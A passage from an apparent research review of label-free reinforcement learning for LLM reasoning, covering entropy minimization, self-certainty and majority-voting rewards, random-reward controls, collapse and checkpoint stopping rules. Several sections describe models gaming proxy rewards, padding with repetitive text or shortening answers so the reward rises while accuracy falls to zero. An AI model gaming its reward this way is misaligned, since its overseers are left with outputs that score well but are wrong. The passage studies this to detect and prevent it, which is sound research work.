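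- A strong enough model improves whatever the reward. Supporters of this view found gains outside the Qwen family and calculated that the effect of clipping is too small to carry a training signal.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) adds the prompt as a factor. One experiment trained OLMo-2, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with random rewards on sequences of random tokens, either alone or with an instruction to solve the problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line. Results differed sharply between the two conditions in all three models. The paper attributes this to the instruction, which can elicit useful behaviour that random updates then sometimes reinforce. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) likewise links such conflicting results to how well the model already suits the task.

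A random reward is not a neutral control for entropy minimization, however. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested a choice between two options with the same average reward. Plain REINFORCE behaved as expected, but GRPO drifted towards whichever option was initially more probable. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) similarly finds that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change the model's entropy. Training with GRPO and a random reward may therefore be an indirect form of entropy minimization, and its success could be evidence for sharpening as much as against it.

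Training that *raises* entropy is a more informative control. Wang's *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance* repeated an earlier experiment that trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single prompt using only an entropy-maximizing loss. Greedy accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 39.8% to 63.8% in 60 steps. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the three confidence rewards raised the same model's score from 53.2% to between 62% and 67% in the first 20 updates. Because raising and lowering entropy both improved accuracy, much of the gain on this model probably comes from something that both kinds of training change, such as answer format.

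RENT's experiments on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct are more favourable to confidence, since the entropy reward beat random rewards there by about 5 points.

Contamination remains a concern because every benchmark that Agarwal and colleagues used for training is older than Qwen2.5-Math, released in September 2024. According to *Checking the Checkers*, the gains from random rewards largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's release. The ICML version of the Ubiquant study, *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning*, still reports substantial gains in mathematics, logic and coding for a 7-billion-parameter model pretrained from scratch on decontaminated data. Memorized test problems are therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, but even a model with clean training data can gain by learning the answer format.

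A few extra runs can test a new result for most of these problems. The starting model should use the best available prompt and temperature. Both it and the trained model should be scored the same way, once requiring the specified format and once accepting any recognizable answer. A run with the same algorithm but random rewards measures the effect of the optimizer alone. At least one test set should be newer than the model. Comparisons between the direct loss and the reward should use several seeds for each and the same number of responses per prompt.

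## Detecting collapse and deciding when to stop

Many published scores for these methods come from a hand-picked checkpoint saved before accuracy fell. The training signal can't guide that choice, because neither objective measures whether answers are right.

### Certainty about a wrong answer

Suppose a model answers a question with a single token. It gives the wrong answer with probability 0.6 and the right one with probability 0.4. As in the earlier yes-or-no example, EM-RL-token changes nothing. For EM-FT and EM-RL-sequence, which follow the same gradient on average here, steps of size 1 on the two logits have the following effect:

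| Steps | Probability of the wrong answer | Entropy (nats) | Accuracy of one sample | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.673 | 40.0% | 98.3% |
| 5 | 0.892 | 0.342 | 10.8% | 59.8% |
| 10 | 0.974 | 0.121 | 2.6% | 19.1% |
| 20 | 0.992 | 0.046 | 0.8% | 6.2% |

If the 60% answer were the right one, the entropies would be the same, but accuracy would rise from 60% to 99.2%. Someone who watches only the loss can't tell these two cases apart. Greedy accuracy doesn't help either, since the most probable answer is wrong from the start. The fall in pass@8 is the clearest sign of damage.

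He et al. produced an extreme case in a real model. They sampled eight responses to each of 1,024 prompts and used majority voting, which gives a reward of 1 to every response with the most common answer in its group. They then made 1,024 updates without recomputing these rewards. The majority reward reached its maximum of 1.0, while accuracy on three competition benchmarks fell to zero.

Confidence could still be used to detect collapse if it reliably separated right from wrong responses to the same question. But Zhou and colleagues found that it performed close to chance for one of their five models, none of which had been trained to maximize the confidence score.

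### Sharpening the initial distribution

He and colleagues explain both the early gains and the later failures as sharpening, in which training amplifies the preferences the model already has. Their main theorem covers majority voting with a KL penalty. If a share $p$ of the model's probability is on the most common answer, the best policy for the current reward gives that answer

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}.$$

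Each full update multiplies the odds of the most common answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. If $\beta = 1$ and a wrong answer starts at probability 0.6, four updates raise it to 0.80, 0.92, 0.97 and then 0.99. A real update produces only part of this change, but the probability still converges to 1 if every update makes progress and the most common answer never changes.

In a test of this on four MATH-500 problems with 1,024 responses per update, the most common answer never changed. Its share of the responses started between 7% and 15% and reached at least 98.5% after 50 steps. That stability is less certain with only eight responses. In the 60/40 example, the right answer would win an outright majority of the first eight responses 17% of the time.

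The theorem also measures the KL penalty from the model just before each update. A penalty measured from the starting model would stop the process at 0.80 in the example with $\beta = 1$. At the coefficients people use, such as 0.005, the limit is so close to 1 that the choice of reference model makes no practical difference.

For other rewards, the paper gives a proof sketch that assumes more probable responses always earn higher rewards. It makes an exception for self-certainty, but averaged log-probability and token entropy don't always satisfy the assumption either. In the earlier filler-word example, longer responses were less probable but had a higher average log-probability, and EM-RL-token could favour an answer with a probability of only 0.05. These rewards push a model towards certainty, but not necessarily about the response that was most probable at the start.

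Sharpening alone doesn't explain why accuracy collapses. If the model only learned to give its original most common answer to each prompt, it would be as accurate as a majority vote over its original samples, which is usually better than a single sample. For accuracy to reach zero, the most common answers must get worse. This can happen because the model uses the same weights for every prompt. For example, a model that learned to give the same answer to every prompt would earn the full majority reward.

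Lu and colleagues constructed a small model in which accuracy rises and then falls. Before training, it gives a common wrong answer 80% of the time, the right answer 19% of the time and a rare wrong answer 1% of the time. Self-certainty in the text that follows is lowest after the common wrong answer, higher after the right answer and highest after the rare wrong answer. Training on self-certainty first moves probability from the common wrong answer to the right one, whose probability peaks at 52%. Probability then moves to the rare wrong answer, and accuracy falls to zero while average self-certainty keeps rising. The example shows that the same reward can cause both the rise and the fall in accuracy, but not that this happens in large models.

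Evidence from individual problems fits the sharpening account better. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each of 25 MATH-500 problems separately, using averaged log-probability as the reward. After 100 passes, the correctness of the greedy answer had changed on only three problems. On two, the greedy answer went from wrong to right because the highest-reward response was usually right. On the third, the highest-reward response alternated between right and wrong, and the greedy answer became wrong.

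They then trained on six problems where the highest-reward response was mostly wrong. Each time, the greedy answers to the two problems that had improved earlier became right again, although neither was in the training data. A reward can therefore reinforce a mistake on one problem and help on another. But they checked for this benefit on only two problems, both already known to improve under sharpening.

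### How each reward fails

For their main comparison, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-Math-17K with GRPO. They used eight responses per prompt, a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and no KL penalty. With majority voting, accuracy at first matched or exceeded that of training on correct answers. It then declined while the majority reward kept rising. After tuning each of five rewards separately, they saw three kinds of failure:

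| Reward | Failure |
|---|---|
| Self-certainty | Slow decline, without collapse in one pass over the data |
| Majority voting | Slow decline, without collapse in one pass over the data |
| Response probability | Very short answers |
| Averaged token entropy | Repetitive text |
| Averaged log-probability | Repetitive text |

They suggest that majority voting lasts longer because it compares only final answers, so the model can't raise its reward by padding the text with predictable tokens. For self-certainty, they cite its comparison with a uniform distribution, which they consider less aggressive than maximizing probability directly.

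The settings strongly affected when majority voting failed. Training was most stable with 64 prompts per batch and one update per batch. Splitting each batch into mini-batches of one caused collapse within 20 steps, because most updates then used outdated rewards. The model collapsed within 180 steps with 32 responses per prompt and within 220 with 16, but training with eight or fewer lasted a full pass over the data. A KL coefficient of 0.005 delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. Even with the most stable settings combined, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes.

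The paper concludes that collapse is inevitable for this kind of reward. Its own results for self-certainty are less clear, since varying the number of responses led to neither collapse nor much improvement. Lu and colleagues, however, saw the self-certainty reward fail completely. On Qwen3-1.7B, average self-certainty rose from 55.0 at step 30 to 61.5 at step 80, while accuracy on the MATH validation set fell from 73.4% to zero. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, self-certainty rose from 33.3 to 36.0 between steps 20 and 40, and accuracy also fell to zero.

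Their learning rate peaked at $3 \times 10^{-6}$, three times that of the other study, and their models had already been through post-training. Either difference could explain the faster collapse. Their KL coefficient of 0.005 did not prevent it.

In one example of this failure, the problem asks for the sum of the proper divisors of 284, and then for the sum of the proper divisors of the result. At training step 20, the model correctly found 220 and then 284. At step 115, it worked out that 284 divided by 2 is 142 but left 142 off its list of divisors. It checked the list several times without adding it, so its first sum was 78 instead of 220. The wrong response was longer (3,641 tokens versus 2,691) and had higher self-certainty (101.6 versus 93.7).

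### Small training sets

He and colleagues found that small training sets can prevent collapse. They trained with majority voting on random subsets of 32 to 16,384 problems, always for 600 steps with 32 problems per step. Training remained stable on 32 or 128 problems, but on subsets of 512 or more, the majority reward rose without a matching rise in correctness. In repeats with three seeds, training never collapsed on 32 problems and always collapsed on 512.

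Training on a small set of problems may change the model's behaviour only on those problems. The KL divergence from the starting model is consistent with this: it was 0.057 after 600 steps on 32 problems, and about twice that on 512.

Another possible explanation is that training largely stopped on its own. Once all eight responses to a prompt agree, every advantage is zero and the prompt causes no further updates, and with 32 problems the model reached agreement quickly. Self-certainty and entropy scores almost never tie, so small training sets may offer much less protection with those rewards. Small sets clearly don't guarantee protection with the direct loss, since accuracy in the Ubiquant team's one-prompt runs fell after about ten steps.

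A small training set can also be the test set. Training with majority voting on the 40 AMC23 problems, without their answers, raised accuracy on AMC23 and AIME 2024, and both then remained stable. Majority voting is therefore reasonably safe for adapting a model to a fixed list of problems.

One run used 32 problems chosen because the model's most common answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. After 100 steps, the majority answers in training were all still wrong, but accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC23 had improved. The rewards can't have taught the model which answers were right, so, as with random rewards, the gain probably came from something else, such as better formatting or less variable output.

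### Using the collapse step to compare models

Some models train longer than others before collapsing, and He and colleagues propose using this time to predict how much a model would gain from reinforcement learning on correct answers. Their "Model Collapse Step" is the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1% during majority-voting training. Reward accuracy is the share of responses whose majority-vote reward matches the reward from checking against the correct answer. A value below 1% means that, for almost every prompt, all the model's responses give the same wrong answer.

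Among seven OLMo, Llama and Qwen models, those that collapsed later gained more on AIME 2024 in a separate training run that used correct answers. The step at which a model collapsed predicted these gains better than the difference between its pass@256 and pass@1 did. Measuring the collapse step for all seven models, with mini-batches of one to speed up collapse, took 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for the full training runs.

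The seven collapse steps were 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195. Most of the correlation could therefore come from the gap between three weak models and four strong ones, which makes the measure more convincing for rejecting poor candidates than for ranking good ones. The paper says the measure needs no reference answers, but its definition of reward accuracy uses them, so detecting the collapse step as defined requires labels even though training does not.

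In the same experiments, the Qwen and Llama base models started with higher entropy than their fine-tuned versions but collapsed sooner, so high starting entropy may not protect a model. Larger size didn't help either, as Qwen3-1.7B-Base remained stable for longer than Qwen3-4B-Base.

### Selective Internal Feedback

Lu and colleagues attribute the failure of self-certainty partly to averaging, since a response with a high mean can still contain uncertain passages. They ranked the tokens in each response by self-certainty and trained separate models on different parts of the ranking. Rewarding the most certain 10% of tokens gave fast early gains and a large later decline. Rewarding the least certain 10% preserved more of the gain and ended at about 60% validation accuracy.

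The voting reward outlined earlier is part of a method called Selective Internal Feedback (SIF). SIF averages a response's ranked token scores in ten windows of 100 tokens. A response beats another if it has the higher average in at least eight windows, and it earns the reward if it beats at least three quarters of the other responses. SIF also excludes responses shorter than 550 tokens and skips prompts where all the rewards are equal. Often no response beats enough of the others to earn the reward, so the model learns nothing from that prompt. Intuitor, by contrast, updates on almost every prompt.

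| Average over 12 benchmarks (%) | Start | Intuitor, best checkpoint | SIF, best checkpoint | SIF, final checkpoint | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.7 | 24.9 | 26.9 | 26.2 | 27.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.0 | 34.5 | 39.1 | 39.2 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2 | 43.5 | 46.6 | 45.3 | 43.8 |

On average, SIF's final checkpoints beat Intuitor's best ones on all three models and were at most 1.3 points below SIF's own best. Some individual scores still fell. On GSM8K, SIF lowered Qwen3-1.7B's score from 88.1 to 83.6, while training on correct answers left it at 88.2. The tests limited responses to 3,072 tokens, so finishing sooner may explain part of the gains on harder problems.

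Simpler changes to Intuitor didn't prevent collapse on Qwen3-1.7B. Randomly discarding 10%, 20% or 40% of the responses gave peaks of about 73% on the MATH validation set but final scores of 0%, 3.1% and 15.1%. Assigning a reward of 1 to the two responses with the highest average self-certainty gave a higher peak, 75.9%, but a final score of 6.1%.

A separate 40-step experiment tested the method without windows, but it was too short to test stability. Removing the windows lowered the average over five benchmarks only from 47.2 to 46.8, compared with 42.7 for Intuitor. Without them, however, only the two responses with the highest average self-certainty in each group of eight are rewarded. This same reward collapsed in the longer run, where accuracy at step 40 was still 65.5%. In the full 115-step run, the windows, the length rule and the skipped prompts may have kept training stable. Each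 of these results comes from a single run.

He and colleagues instead recommend rewards based on checks that are easier than the task. They tested this on Countdown, a puzzle where the model combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that judged its own solutions with a verification prompt learned more than one trained on averaged log-probability. Its judgments became less accurate around step 200 but recovered, and the share of correct solutions kept rising throughout. The instruction-tuned model succeeded with both verification prompts, but the base model succeeded with only one.

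### What to measure during training

Accuracy on labelled problems is the only measurement here that detects collapse directly. The others help to explain a decline or warn of one.

| Measurement | With the direct loss | With a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on a small labelled set | Can fall while the loss keeps improving | Can fall to zero while the reward keeps rising |
| Response length | May drift either way, since the loss gives no credit for stopping | Shrinks with response probability or summed rewards; may grow with averaged rewards |
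| Repetition | A possible side effect of sharper distributions | A direct way to raise an averaged reward |
| Truncated responses | A rising share suggests that the end token is losing probability | A rising share suggests padding or endless checking; a falling share may explain gains |
| Token entropy | Falls by design; near zero, little gradient remains | A sudden fall is an early warning |
| Pass@k | A fall means the model is losing less likely right answers | Has the same meaning, and shows whether sampling can still find better responses |

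The entries in the direct-loss column are based more on the loss's gradient than on experiments. He et al. and Lu et al. trained only with rewards. The Ubiquant team's one-prompt runs don't show whether EM-FT tends to fail through repetition, truncation or confident mistakes. A long EM-FT run with all six measurements recorded, alongside a reward run on the same prompts, would answer this.

Entropy thresholds are hard to set in advance. In Lu and colleagues' runs, entropy fell from 0.096 to 0.028 nats on Qwen3-1.7B and from 0.072 to 0.016 on Llama as accuracy collapsed. A threshold of 0.05 would have separated the earlier and later checkpoints for both models, but choosing it requires seeing the accuracies first. It might not suit another model, temperature or type of problem.

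Simple word counts are a weak test for repetition. In Lu and colleagues' comparison of Intuitor's best and final checkpoints, the share of the most frequent word rose only from 9.1% to 11.5%. Counting repeated sequences of several words and reading a few of the longest responses would probably work better.

For pass@k, it is best to draw more than $k$ responses and average over all possible groups of $k$. If $c$ of $n$ responses are right, the estimate for one problem is

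$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

If two of 16 responses are right, pass@8 is already 76.7%, so sharpening should raise pass@1 more than pass@8. When Lu and colleagues used SIF to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on unlabelled test problems, pass@1 rose by an average of 13.2 points over seven benchmarks and pass@8 by 4.8. The model therefore became more consistent without losing right answers it could previously find in eight attempts.

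Tasks without a right answer need a measure of diversity instead, because quality scores can rise while diversity falls. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, trained models on writing tasks with log-probability as the reward. If a fixed model computes this reward, the best policy in any context is always to write that model's most probable token. The outputs did become more formulaic and less varied, but the scores from a judging model mostly improved. On LongBench-Write, for example, the score rose from 83.1 to 84.5.

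### A stopping rule

A few hundred labelled problems are enough to catch a severe collapse. With 200 problems and an accuracy of 70%, the score has a standard error of 3.2 points. In the run that discarded 10% of responses, accuracy was 73.1% at step 20, 63.1% at step 30 and 45.8% at step 40. The drop from step 20 to step 30 is about two standard errors of the difference between two scores, and the drop from step 20 to step 40 is almost six.

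When low trajectory entropy is the reward, a workable rule is to validate every five to ten updates, saving a checkpoint each time, and to stop after two consecutive scores more than two standard errors below the best one. The best checkpoint becomes the final model. When training on one prompt with the direct loss, performance peaks so early that validation is needed after every step or two.

The reported accuracy should come from labelled problems that weren't used to choose the checkpoint. Lu and colleagues chose their best checkpoints on the MATH test set, which includes the MATH-500 problems, so those checkpoints' MATH-500 scores may be slightly inflated. SIF's final-checkpoint scores don't have this problem.

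### Whether early stopping is still label-free

If labelled data is used for early stopping, the finished model depends on labels even though the gradients do not use them. Choosing one of 12 checkpoints conveys less than four bits of information, which is far too little to teach a model any mathematics, but the choice can make the difference between 73% accuracy and 0%.

An accurate description would be "training without labels, with checkpoint selection on 200 labelled problems". A fair baseline should also use those 200 problems, for example to choose the starting model's prompt and temperature or to fine-tune it directly. If the baseline performs as well, the unlabelled training has added no benefit.

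The distinction matters most where labels are unavailable. He et al. motivate label-free training partly by the prospect of models that surpass human experts, because people could not reliably check such models' answers. Labelled problems from an easier or related field could then help decide when to stop training, but accuracy may peak at a different step in the target field.

Stopping after a fixed number of steps avoids choosing a checkpoint by its score. In their test-time experiments with SIF, Lu and colleagues reported the result after 80 steps, whatever the accuracy. By then, pass@1 and pass@8 were above their starting values on all seven benchmarks for both models tested. A fixed stopping point is label-free for a new set of problems only if the step count, learning rate and other settings come from earlier work and nobody adjusts them after seeing the new scores.
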